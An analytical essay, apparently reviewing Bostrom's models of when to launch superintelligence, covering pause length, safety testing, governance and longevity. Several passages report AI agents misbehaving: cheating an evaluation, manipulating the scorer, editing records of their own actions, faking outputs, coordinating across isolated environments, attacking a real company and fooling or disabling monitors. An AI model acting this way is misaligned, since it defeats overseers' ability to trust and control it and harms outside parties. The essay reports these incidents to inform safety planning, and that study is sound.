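The date can slip much further if the people in charge are always about the same age. Bostrom describes a group that is neither very old nor very sick and so has good reason to wait decades. When the chosen date comes, a new group of the same age has taken over and has its own reasons to delay. For example, 41-year-olds who face a 50% risk today should plan to launch in 19 years, when they are 60 and the risk is about 7%. But the 41-year-olds in charge then should wait another eight or nine years. If 41-year-olds always decided in their own interests, they would launch only when the risk had fallen to 1.4%,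 which would take about 34 years.

They would still launch eventually. The launch would be delayed forever only if the people deciding always had a lower death rate than a successful launch would give them. American children between 10 and 15 have a death rate of about 0.016% a year, compared with 0.07% after a successful launch. If 12-year-olds always made the decision, cared only about their own life expectancy and looked only a year ahead, they would have no reason to launch.

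People could also keep putting the launch off through procrastination. Bostrom compares this to someone who resolves to swim but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. People often give far more weight to a harm they face now than to the same harm later, so they might sincerely plan to launch in ten years and then postpone it each time the date arrives. He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent endless delay, but he worries more about delay if a single dominant developer or an international body controls the timing.

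A commitment that binds future decision-makers could stop the date from slipping. But if people today chose the date for their own benefit, they would expose the 1.3 billion people born in the meantime to a risk chosen without regard to their interests. A commitment to launch at a certain level of risk, instead of on a certain date, would at least adjust to faster or slower safety progress, but people would still have to decide whose death rate should set that level.

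## Is it better to slow development or to pause before deployment?

People who want to wait for safer AI can slow the development of superintelligence, or they can build it and then pause before deploying it. As many people die during a one-year delay either way, but the delay may not improve safety by the same amount. The earlier models treat the two options alike because they assume that superintelligence is ready today and that safety work always reduces the risk at the same rate.

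### A model with two stages

Bostrom drops both assumptions and divides the wait into two stages. The first lasts until people have a system they could launch. Until then, safety researchers can study only weaker systems and can't be sure their methods will work on the final one, so they cut the risk by a moderate 5% or 10% a year. The second stage is a deliberate pause before launch. Researchers can now examine the finished system, see how it behaves in confinement and use it to speed up their work. Bostrom expects large gains at first and smaller ones once researchers have solved the easier problems.

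| Part of the pause | Length | Yearly cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 years (3.6 months) | 70% |
| Second | 1 year | 25% |
| Third | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| Last | no limit | 2% |

On these figures, the first year of a pause cuts the risk by 43%, while an extra year of development cuts it by 5% or 10%. A pause before deployment would therefore be a far better use of a year. But the figures are illustrative, and Bostrom gives no data for them.

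Suppose the system already exists and launching it today would carry a 20% risk. After 3.6 months of very fast progress, the risk is 20% × 0.3^0.3, or 13.9%. Another year of slower progress cuts that by 25%, to about 10.5%. Over those 1.3 years, about 3% of people die at the model's death rate, or about 1% at the real one. Out of every 1,000 people alive today, 800 would reach the long life in expectation with an immediate launch, compared with 867 if the launch came after the pause, even at the model's higher death rate.

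Waiting longer isn't worthwhile, because progress then slows. The model uses the preferences from Bostrom's risk-averse case: 3% discounting, life twice as good after the launch, and a risk aversion of 0.26. After 1.3 years, people with these preferences should launch once the risk is down to about 9% if another year of work would cut it by 25%, or about 27% if another year would cut it by only 5%. A risk of 10.5% lies between these thresholds, so they should work until progress slows and then launch.

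The same thing happens in many other cases, which is why so many of the best pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. The table gives some of Bostrom's results. The risk shown is for a launch today, before any first-stage safety work.

| First stage | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, later progress 5% a year | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
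| 5 years at 5% | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.0 years |
| 5 years at 10% | 1.5 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.0 years | 4.5 years |
| 10 years at 5% | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years at 10% | none | none | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

Bostrom tries 56 combinations. In 12 of them people should launch as soon as the system exists, in 31 they should pause for at most 1.3 years, and in the other 13 they should pause for between two and just over six years. Pauses are shorter after a long first stage because researchers have already removed much of the risk. Cutting the remaining risk by 10% a year for twenty years would reduce a 95% risk to under 12% before the pause began.

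### How long might the first stage last?

Forecasts differ partly because people define the goal differently. Häggström reports that Dario Amodei thought early in 2026 that a "country of geniuses" in a data centre might arrive by late 2026, or perhaps a few years later. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected in October that AGI would arrive within two to three years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, with a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

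Three of these four forecasts have the first stage ending in less than five years, between Bostrom's case with no first stage and his five-year case. Erdil's date falls between the ten-year and twenty-year cases. If the three earlier forecasts are right, researchers have little time to reduce the risk before the pause, so a good pause matters more.

### Speeding up in order to pause

In Bostrom's model, people can also shorten the first stage, even to zero. The next table shows the best launch dates when the first stage would normally take ten years and safety work during that stage cuts the risk by 10% a year.

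| Risk today | Best launch if the first stage takes ten years | Best launch if people can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 years from now | 3.6 months from now |
| 20% | 10.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 11.0 years | 4.1 years |
| 80% | 11.3 years | 8.0 years |
| 95% | 11.3 years | 9.5 years |

At a risk of 20% or 50%, people should spend no time on the development stage and the whole wait on the pause. Even at 95%, they should shorten development somewhat and pause for longer. The fastest safety work can start only once the system exists, so finishing it sooner lets that work start sooner.

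This is why Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI and being ready to slow down just before full deployment. Some readers have taken up only the first half of this advice. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) reports that Beff Jezos, a leading advocate of faster AI development, praised Bostrom for endorsing acceleration.

The case for speed depends heavily on the death rate and on impatience. If people count only years of life and die at the real rate of 0.8% a year, the best time to launch is about six years from now if the risk is 20% and 14.6 years from now if it is 50%. At 50%, they should let development take its full ten years and then pause for 4.6 more. If they also discount the future at 3% and expect the quality of life to double after the launch, the best dates move up to 1.3 and 6.1 years from now. At the real death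 rate, then, the main reason to hurry development is that people want a better life soon.

Speeding up also carries the risk that the pause won't happen. One commenter on the forum version compared the plan to driving fast towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second, and called it "the Tokyo Drift strategy", after the film. Suppose the risk is 20% and the first stage would normally take five years at 10% progress. People can skip that stage and plan a pause of 1.3 years, or let it run and plan a pause of 3.6 months. The table shows the share of people alive today who would reach the long life, at the real death rate.

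| | The pause happens | The pause fails |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the first stage | 89% | 80% |
| Let it take five years | 88% | 85% |

Hurrying gains less than one percentage point if the pause happens and loses almost five if it doesn't, so it is the better choice only if the chance of the pause not happening is below about one in eight. People who discount at 3% and expect life to become twice as good have more reason to hurry, because hurrying leaves them better off if the pause happens and about as well off as slowing down if it doesn't.

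Nobody can really skip the first stage, and Bostrom thinks technical difficulty and competition largely determine its length. In practice, the advice is mostly a reason not to slow development.

### Testing the system during the pause

The models so far assume that people know how dangerous the system is, but Bostrom also considers one in which they don't. The starting risk is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and people consider each equally likely. Safety work lowers the true risk, and researchers test the system each time another fifth has been removed. The probability that the system fails a test equals the true risk at that moment.

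Suppose the system already exists. The first test comes after about two months, when the seven possible risks have fallen by a fifth, to an average of 40%. A system with a 4% risk passes 96% of the time and one with a 76% risk passes 24% of the time, so a pass makes the lower risks more likely. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possible risk by the probability of the test result given that risk. By this rule, a pass lowers the average risk to 24% and a failure raises it to 64%. The second test comes only after about seven months. A single test does little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, because a system would pass 90% of the time in one case and 80% in the other.

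People then need a rule for responding to test results rather than a fixed launch date. Bostrom finds the best rule by working backwards from the last possible date. At each step, he compares the value of launching with the value of waiting for more evidence. Tests can shorten or lengthen the average pause, as two of his cases show. In both, the third part of the pause cuts the risk by 10% a year.

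| | System exists now | System is five years away |
|---|---|---|
| Average pause without tests | 6.3 years | 1.5 years |
| Average pause with tests | 4.2 years | 3.0 years |
| Average risk at launch without tests | 15.4% | 15.1% |
| Average risk at launch with tests | 16.9% | 11.5% |
| Gain in expected utility | 2.95% | 1.71% |

If the system exists now and there are no tests, people must wait 6.3 years in case it is very dangerous. With tests, they can launch earlier if it keeps passing, which shortens the wait by two years on average but slightly raises the risk. If the system is five years away, researchers will have reduced the risk before the pause starts, so without tests people launch fairly soon. With tests, they catch some of the dangerous systems and hold those back for longer.

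The gains are small partly because the tests are rare and weak. The model also assumes that a dangerous system fails them more often than a safe one, but a capable system might cheat. In July 2026, AI agents cheated on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym while OpenAI was evaluating them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by Redwood Research and the evaluation group METR. The agents found a general way to cheat within hours, then spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. They swapped the programs they were supposed to attack, and tried to manipulate the automatic scorer and edit the records of their own actions.

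More than 7% of the transcripts contained faked outputs. The ones the investigators saw were easy to spot and rarely seemed intended to deceive humans, but a superintelligence might hide its cheating much better. If dangerous systems passed the tests as often as safe ones, the results would not help distinguish between them, and a higher pass rate among dangerous systems would make a pass evidence of danger and therefore a reason to wait.

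### Does working with the finished system bring rapid safety gains?

The case for a short pause depends largely on rapid early safety gains. If safety work during the pause instead cuts the risk by only 5% a year from the start, and preferences are the same as before, people facing a 20% risk should launch almost at once and people facing a 50% risk should wait about nine years. With the rapid early gains, both groups should wait 1.3 years.

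Evidence from 2026 somewhat supports the idea that researchers learn much from real systems. The investigators of the ExploitGym incident read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and could tell why most of the agents had joined in. A wider review by METR (2026) found that the most advanced models relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. It also found that companies' monitoring systems caught many harmful actions but varied in quality, and that agents could disable or fool them.

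OpenAI has also tried a pause. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Training resumed without live internet access, and with a central system that could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Axios had reported an earlier two-week pause in some of the company's training in August. These measures fix a known weakness in containment, but nobody has measured how much they lowered the chance of a catastrophe. They also responded to an accident during development, whereas in Bostrom's pause developers would examine a finished system for dangers that nobody has seen yet.

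A finished system could help with safety research only as far as people could trust its work. A misaligned system might give bad advice about how to align it, so researchers would need another way to check that advice. The system would also have to stay much the same during the pause. If a developer used those months to make it more capable, researchers would have to start again on a more dangerous system.

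### Danger before the launch

In the two-stage model, all the risk of catastrophe comes at launch. But a system could escape from its developer, or someone could steal it, while researchers were still studying it.

The ExploitGym incident began as cheating on a test. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had put in separate closed environments, found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. According to Greenblatt, their most common reason for joining was to find out how the scorer worked. An internal model carried out most of the attack. Anthropic describes four similar cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real outside systems. Anthropic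 concluded that the models had recklessly discounted signs that the targets were real. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

These agents acted on the outside world before anyone had decided to deploy them, and a far more capable system that did the same could cause the catastrophe the pause was meant to prevent. None of these agents was trying to take over the world, though, and METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious steps to gain lasting power.

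If the starting risk is 20%, only years of life count, and people die at the model's rate, the 1.3-year pause is better than an immediate launch as long as the chance of a catastrophe during the pause is below about 8%. Most of the benefit comes early, though. The first 3.6 months are worthwhile if the chance of a catastrophe in that time is below about 6%, but for the remaining year the limit is only about 1.5%, or 3% at the real death rate. Even a fairly small danger before launch is therefore a reason to keep the pause short, or to keep the system switched off except when researchers need it.

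A pause could also become more dangerous for reasons unrelated to the system. Bostrom suggests that AI just below the level of AGI might help people make bioweapons, flood the world with autonomous drones or set off a major war. Such AI might also improve medicine, but clinical trials and worldwide distribution take years, so deaths seem more likely to rise at first than to fall. To model this, Bostrom doubles the mortality rate during the pause, from 2.5% to 5% a year. If the system already exists and later progress is 5% a year, the best pause shrinks from 1.3 years to 6.6 months at a risk of 20%, and from 6.3 years to 2.6 years at 80%. At 50% it stays at 1.3 years.

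Bostrom calls this effect fairly modest, but the assumption behind it is extreme. A 5% death rate would mean about 400 million deaths a year, more than six times the present number, so ordinary increases in mortality would hardly change the best pause.

### Who would do the pausing?

Bostrom compares three kinds of pause. A leading developer could use up its lead over competitors, a government could impose a moratorium, or countries could agree on a ban.

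The first kind needs no new law or agency, and it ends by itself when a rival catches up. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive, but says the leader is only a few months ahead and may be hard to identify. On his figures, a pause that short could still be valuable, since three months would cut a 20% risk to about 15%. Whether the leader should pause also depends on who might launch first. If a careless rival's system carried a 40% risk, a leader whose own system started at 20% should take the full 1.3-year pause only if the chance of the rival launching during it were below about one in four.

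Many people who work at AI companies doubt that a single developer could realistically stop on its own. In July 2026 they published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It drew 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and soon had more than 1,200. Fortune (2026) reports that the statement asks the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI down if that becomes necessary, and that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. Sam Altman says in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that he has discussed the need for slower development with White House officials. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that by September Pachocki was writing that "racing forward at all costs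 seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes.

The statement is compatible with "slow to berth", since it asks for the ability to slow down later, not for a halt now. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill likewise says that having this option will be extremely valuable. But the statement is harder to reconcile with "swift to harbor". Governments need time to write laws, train inspectors and negotiate with one another, so the faster companies finish the first stage, the less likely anyone will be able to enforce the pause that follows.

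A government moratorium could last longer than a company's lead. Bostrom thinks it would also bring more bureaucracy, a greater chance of lasting too long, and possibly an exemption for the military. It would be easier to end if officials had wanted a limited pause for technical reasons than if politicians had won support by making the idea of superintelligence taboo.

The strictest current proposal in the United States is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) says the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Such a ban would stop work in the first stage, when, on Bostrom's assumptions, a year's delay improves safety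 the least. The bill's supporters could answer that once the system exists, it may be too late to stop anyone from launching it.

An international ban would leave fewer places for the work to continue. In June 2026 Anthropic called for the world's leading developers to agree to pause temporarily or at least slow down, because AI might soon be able to improve itself without human oversight, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). Bostrom warns that the least cooperative countries would carry on in secret if a global ban were weakly enforced, and that a strongly enforced ban might never end. He finds a limited agreement more practical. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed time while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

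### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. The public might ignore later warnings if a pause came too early and seemed pointless, or if people warned of a disaster that didn't happen. Work on AI could move to less careful developers, military programmes or countries that cheat on an agreement. A pause could also cause a recession, provoke extremism or lead companies to push safety researchers aside, and governments might build an oppressive surveillance system to enforce it. Meanwhile, people would remain exposed to dangers that better AI could have reduced. Bostrom grants that even a failed campaign might do some good, for example by increasing funding for safety research.

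One commenter on the forum version, who supports a pause, called most of the list "strawmen". The commenter wrote that a pause in 2023 might have come too early, but one in 2026 probably would not. The commenter also argued that the world economy prospered before advanced AI and does not depend on it now, and that AI had already polarised people without any pause.

The commenter also argued that many items merely describe a pause that fails, for instance because development continues in secret. This is true, but if a failed attempt would leave the world worse off than no attempt, someone deciding whether to campaign for a pause has to account for the chance of failure. The commenter's better point is that a failed pause isn't necessarily more dangerous than racing ahead. Secret projects would probably have less money and fewer researchers than today's companies, which could slow them down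 even if it also made them less careful.

On surveillance, the commenter pointed out that governments control nuclear material and chemical weapons without global totalitarianism, and claimed that large data centres are currently no harder to control. The comparison is fair as long as advanced AI needs huge, easily spotted buildings. It would weaken if better algorithms let people train dangerous systems on ordinary computers, a danger Bostrom lists.

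If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause on AI development, companies could make a sudden leap when the pause ended, and society would have had no chance to adapt to the stages in between. The commenter replied that a real pause would stop that progress too. But that would require much wider controls, since faster chips have many other uses and a new algorithm may need only a few people and a whiteboard. A pause of a few months just before deployment leaves less time for this progress to accumulate than a pause of many years.

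Bostrom's last worry is that a temporary pause might become permanent. The commenter thought a realistic global pause would have no fixed length and would end when the world agreed either that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking. That might take decades, and on Bostrom's figures the later years would do little for people alive today. If the risk starts at 20%, a pause of 6.3 years would lower it to about 8%. Ten more years of cutting the remaining risk by 2% a year would lower it to 6.6%, but at the actual death rate about 8% of the people still alive would die in that time. A rule that allowed a launch once a system had met set safety standards could prevent such an overlong pause. Bostrom thinks this rule might in theory be better than an outright ban, but he doubts that anyone could write the standards precisely enough.

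## What if people could live longer without superintelligence?

The main drawback of waiting for safer AI is that people die in the meantime. If medicine kept more of them alive, waiting would do less harm. People would also have more to lose from a failed launch, because they could otherwise expect to live longer. Both effects lower the launch threshold, (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). The table shows how far it falls in the basic model if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year.

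| Fall in yearly deaths before launch | Launch threshold | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| A quarter | 14.5% | 3.0 years | 11.7 years |
| Half | 10.0% | 6.6 years | 15.3 years |
| Nine-tenths | 1.7% | 23.6 years | 32.3 years |

If the death rate fell to the level expected after a successful launch, the threshold would be zero. Superintelligence would then not lengthen people's lives, so they would have reason to risk a launch only if it made their lives better.

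### A breakthrough that people can see coming

The best launch date can change before death rates fall. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, because most people could expect to live that long. He says fewer people would die during that wait than during a ten-year wait today. Five years at the present death rate and 45 years at a tenth of it would bring as many deaths as 9.5 years at the present rate.

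That calculation assumes that deaths fall by 90% too, which slower ageing alone would not achieve. A 79-year-old who stopped ageing would still have a nearly 5% chance of dying each year, and would probably not live another 50 years. A 41-year-old who stopped ageing would keep a yearly risk well below 1%. So a drug that slows ageing would mostly help the young, who already face little risk from waiting, while old people would need treatments that reverse ageing.

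Suppose that in five years a treatment will cut deaths by 90%, and that the risk from AI today is 20%. In the basic model, people who don't expect the treatment launch superintelligence after eight months and get about 1,121 years in expectation. People who do expect it should wait nearly 24 years, which gives them about 1,181. For people who are unsure, waiting five years to find out is worthwhile as long as the chance of the treatment is above about 31%.

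The treatment could also be too far off to be worth waiting for. The next table shows the longest time people should wait for a treatment that is certain to come and will cut deaths by 90%.

| Risk today | If 2.5% of people die each year | If 0.8% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7 years | 19 years |
| 50% | 16 years | 28 years |

The 0.8% column is closer to reality, though its figures are somewhat too high. So if medicine could sharply reduce deaths within about two decades, it could change the best launch date for people alive today.

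### Longer lives and the length of a pause

Bostrom uses his two-stage model to test what happens if mortality drops to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as the system exists. This is the rate he expects after a successful launch. The table gives his results if the system exists today and later safety progress is 5% a year.

| Risk today | Ordinary mortality, 3% discounting | Low mortality, 3% discounting | Low mortality, 1.5% discounting |
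|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 24.7 years | 41.2 years |

At a starting risk of 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 if the death rate falls, and to 14.9 if people are also more patient. The risk at launch falls from 26% to 20% in the first case and 17% in the second. About 1% of people would die during the 14.9-year pause, compared with 3% during the 1.3-year pause at the model's ordinary death rate.

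Bostrom gives two reasons why the effect isn't larger. First, most of the safety gains come early in the pause, so extending it adds little. Second, people would still discount the future even if they stopped dying. At a 3% discount rate, a year's delay without deaths would reduce the value of a successful launch by about 3.1%, compared with 5.5% at the model's ordinary death rate. At a 1.5% discount rate, the loss without deaths would be only 1.6%.

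Even if nobody died at all, Bostrom says, people might still want to launch without an extremely long delay, provided that life afterwards would be much better, that they were impatient for it, and that safety kept improving. The threshold formula with discounting and better lives gives the same result. If mortality is the same before and after the launch, it becomes

p* = (1 − 1/k) · (m1 + ρ)/(m1 + ρ + r)

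where k is how many times better life would be. With k = 2, 3% discounting and 10% progress, the threshold is 11.3%, down from 24.7% at the model's ordinary death rate. With k = 1 it is zero.

### The missing probability

A commenter on the forum version argued that the paper should have estimated the chance of a medical breakthrough that extends life without superintelligence. Bostrom explores safety progress through many scenarios and discount rates, but treats such a breakthrough only as a variation on the main results. The commenter pointed out that the main tables therefore assume almost no chance of one, although Bostrom says it could make the best date considerably later. Another commenter replied that Bostrom had covered the subject by modelling a fall in deaths, which he found lengthened the wait. That model shows how a breakthrough would affect the timing, but it doesn't address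 the first commenter's question of how likely one is.

Bostrom answered without giving a number. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a later launch better for existing people, but said that it had been slow so far and that expensive treatments might take a long time to reach most of the world. He had some hope that AI short of superintelligence could speed up the research. He saw this as another reason to pause late rather than early, because people would then have better medical AI to use while they waited.

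He also noted that longer-lived people would still face nuclear war, engineered pandemics and the breakdown of society. If people could become safe from those dangers as well as from ageing, he thinks the interests of existing people would favour much slower and more cautious AI development.

### Could death rates fall within two or three decades?

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is an example of how long drug development takes even when AI helps. Insilico Medicine (2026), which found the drug with generative AI, gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial in September 2026, normally the last stage before a company applies for approval. 金融界 (2026), a Chinese financial news site, reports that the trial will enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China, treat them for 52 weeks and measure how fast their lung capacity declines. Although AI can shorten the search for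 a drug, the full results of this trial can't come until a year after the last patient joins.

Rentosertib may also affect ageing itself. Öz (2026), in *AI-Designed Drug Makes Patients' Blood Look Biologically Younger, Study Shows*, reports that six "ageing clocks", computer models that estimate biological age from proteins in the blood, rated treated patients as younger. But sick lungs might make a patient's blood look old, in which case any effective treatment would make it look younger. Garth (2026), in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test*, identifies this as the main problem in interpreting the result.

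A younger result on a biological age test also doesn't necessarily mean a longer life. Griffin (2026), in *The Best of 2026, the deep dive*, describes a drug that cut a particle linked to heart disease by about 78% without reducing heart attacks.

Partial reprogramming, the most direct attempt to make old cells young again, is at an earlier stage. It switches on a few genes that may return a cell to a more youthful state without changing what kind of cell it is. According to Scientific American's *World-first*, Life Biosciences announced on 9 June that it had treated the first participant in its trial for a form of glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The Phase 1 trial mainly tests safety, and Veeva's *Evaluating ER-100 for safety in people with glaucoma* says that researchers will follow participants for up to five years. Success would show that the method can be safe in the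 eye, which is far from rejuvenating a whole body.

Testing whether a drug prevents deaths takes more people than testing whether it slows a disease. About 0.3% of Americans in their forties die each year, so researchers would need to follow nearly 6,000 of them for five years to have a good chance of detecting a drug that halved their deaths. If the drug worked quickly, following about 2,000 people aged 79 for one year would be enough. Researchers could therefore get answers fastest by testing the drug on the people who most need it.

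A large fall in deaths by the 2040s is still possible. A treatment now in its first trial could reach patients in the 2030s, and AI may produce many more candidates. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in August 2026 that very powerful AI would make it possible to cure most human disease in about five to ten years, so his forecast is little guide to what medicine could do without such AI. No treatment has yet been shown to slow ageing in people, let alone cut deaths by 90%, so it would be unwise to plan a launch date around one.

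### Preserving the dying

Cryonics is another way to reduce what people lose by waiting for superintelligence. After a person's legal death, a cryonics company uses chemicals to limit ice damage and stores the body or brain at about −196 °C, in the hope that future technology can revive the person. Other methods preserve the brain's structure with chemicals such as formaldehyde. Advocates argue that long-term memories and personality depend mainly on the connections between brain cells, which last for a while after the heart stops.

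Let c be the share of people who die during the wait whom a successful superintelligence could later revive. In the basic model, a fraction m0 of people still die each year, but only m0(1 − c) are lost for good. The risk worth accepting today becomes

p* = (m0(1 − c) − m1) / (m0(1 − c) + r)

With c = 50% and 10% progress a year, the threshold falls from about 19% to 10%, the same as if medicine had halved the number of deaths. The best waits are slightly longer than in that case, at 7.4 years if the initial risk is 20% and 17.3 years if it is 50%. The number of preserved people grows during the wait, and a catastrophe at launch would destroy their chance of revival along with everyone else's lives.

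A commenter on the forum version argued that if superintelligence could probably recover minds from preserved brains, it is absurd for the basic model to recommend launching immediately at a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year. The objection is right if c is above about 54%. At the real death rate of 0.8%, people in that position should wait even without cryonics.

Another commenter turned Bostrom's launch-now-or-never argument into a case for cryonics. A 3% chance of another 1,400 years is worth 42 years in expectation, whether it comes from a launch with a 97% risk or from preservation that fails 97% of the time. But preservation doesn't endanger anyone else, and a person who is already dying gives up almost nothing by trying it.

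Much depends on whether brain preservation works. In surveys run by researchers who favour it, neuroscientists gave a median chance of 40% that a well-preserved brain would retain its long-term memories, and doctors typically gave a 25% chance that a preserved patient could ever be revived. These are only opinions, since nobody has yet revived a preserved person. Supporters add that anyone who expects superintelligence to master biology should not rule out that it could restore a well-preserved brain. That is fair if the brain still contains the necessary information, but even a superintelligence could not recover memories that decay or ice had erased.

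Very few people choose cryonics. Centauri Dreams' *Do You Really Want to Live Forever?* (2024) counts a little over 200 people at Alcor and another 200 at the Cryonics Institute, two of the main organisations. About 400 people die worldwide every three and a half minutes. If the doctors' 25% is right and one dying person in ten were preserved, c would be 2.5% and the threshold would fall only from 18.6% to 18.2%. Even if everyone were preserved, it would fall to 14.5%.

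Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods preserve people well enough and have done so for decades. He thinks the obstacles are mainly social. Hardly anyone signs up, and people dislike the thought of being cut off from their lives and waking in an unfamiliar world. Preservation also doesn't prevent the illness and decline that come before death. More funding and better evidence could make it more popular, but a large change in uptake would have to come soon to affect a launch in the next decade.

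### Narrower AI and smarter people

Several commenters rejected the choice between building superintelligence and giving up its benefits. One argued that people could get very large benefits from technology, including AI, without building a single system that is both autonomous and good at everything. Better tools for reasoning might also help people avoid unwise gambles with more powerful AI later. The drug rentosertib is a modest example, since AI helped to find it without being superintelligent.

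The disagreement is partly about whether narrower AI would be safe. In the discussion of *The costs of caution*, one participant argues that caution with large language models need not delay medical progress, because medicine can use other kinds of AI. Another replies that AI specialised in biology looks extremely dangerous, because a system as good with viral genomes as GPT-4 was with language could threaten civilisation. A tool for designing treatments might also help someone design a disease. Restricting access could reduce that danger, but if such tools were widely available, they might raise the death rate.

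Other commenters would rather make humans more intelligent, so that smarter researchers could extend life and solve AI alignment. According to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares have a similar proposal, which is to have genetically engineered geniuses help humanity through the transition to superintelligence after a very long delay.

That plan would take decades, since a child born in 2030 would be 25 in 2055. It makes most sense for people who think the danger is high and current safety work is slow. Suppose the risk is 50%, safety work cuts it by only 1% a year, and 0.8% of people die each year. The best launch date is then about 21 years away and gives people about 724 years in expectation. If a new generation of researchers could bring the risk down to 5% in 30 years, waiting for them would give about 1,073 years. But if ordinary safety work already cuts the risk by 10% a year, the risk will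 fall to about 2% in those 30 years, and the new researchers would arrive too late to help much.

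## How does the answer change when future generations count?

People who die of old age while waiting for safer AI lose their chance of a much longer life, but humanity goes on because other people are born. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival will therefore mind a delay much less. In the basic model, 2.5% of the people alive today die during each year of waiting. Humanity's only risk from waiting is the background extinction hazard, x, the yearly chance that everyone dies from something other than the launch.

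### A threshold for humanity's survival

The chance that humanity lasts until a launch t years from now is e^(−xt), and the chance that it then survives the launch is 1 − p(t). Its overall chance of survival is

S(t) = e^(−xt) · (1 − p(t))

Differentiating with respect to t gives

S′(t) = e^(−xt) · [r · p(t) − x · (1 − p(t))]

Waiting helps as long as the bracket is positive. Setting it to zero gives the launch threshold that maximises survival:

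p* = x/(x + r)

This is the threshold for existing people with x in place of m0 and zero in place of m1, since the model assumes that a successful launch ends all danger of extinction.

If x is 0.1% a year and safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the threshold is 0.94%. At that level, another year of work would lower the risk from the launch by about a tenth of a percentage point, and humanity would have about the same chance of dying out in the meantime. If the risk today is 20%, the best wait is

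ln(0.20/0.0094)/0.1054 = 29 years

compared with eight months for existing people. If the risk today is 50%, it is 38 years instead of 9.4.

The two answers differ most when safety work is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, launching at once is best for existing people in the basic model, while waiting 170 years is best for humanity's survival.

Binder's 2021 model of AGI deployment gives the same result in a more general form. People should launch when another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by a smaller proportion than x. Binder illustrates this with the same figures, 10% progress and a 0.1% hazard.

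In this model, never launching is the worst choice, because a constant hazard eventually kills everyone, while even a very dangerous launch offers some chance of escaping it. But the model places no value on the time before extinction. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity could expect to last another 1,000 years without superintelligence, and many people would consider those years well worth having.

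Binder also warns that sharing a safety technique could increase the danger. Suppose a government fears nuclear war and puts its own chance of destruction at 1% a year. It would do best to launch superintelligence once the risk from AI falls to 8.7%, far above the level that is best for humanity. A published technique that cut the risk from 15% to 8% would lead it to launch immediately. Without the technique, it would still launch about five years later, at 8.7%. Sharing does harm only if others could have used those five years to stop the government or make it feel safer.

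### How large is the background hazard?

The table shows the best waits for humanity's survival at different values of x, with 10% safety progress a year.

| Background hazard per year | Launch threshold | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 0.03% | 62 years | 71 years |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years |
| 0.5% | 4.5% | 14 years | 23 years |
| 1% | 8.7% | 7.9 years | 16.6 years |
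| 2% | 16.0% | 2.1 years | 10.8 years |
| 2.4% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |

The waits when future generations count match those for existing people when the extinction risk, x, reaches about 2.4% a year. With the real death rate of 0.8%, they match at about 0.7%. But extinction would also kill everyone alive today, so for the waits to match at those levels, extinction would have to cause nearly all deaths. If people also kept dying of old age and disease, existing people would still want to launch sooner.

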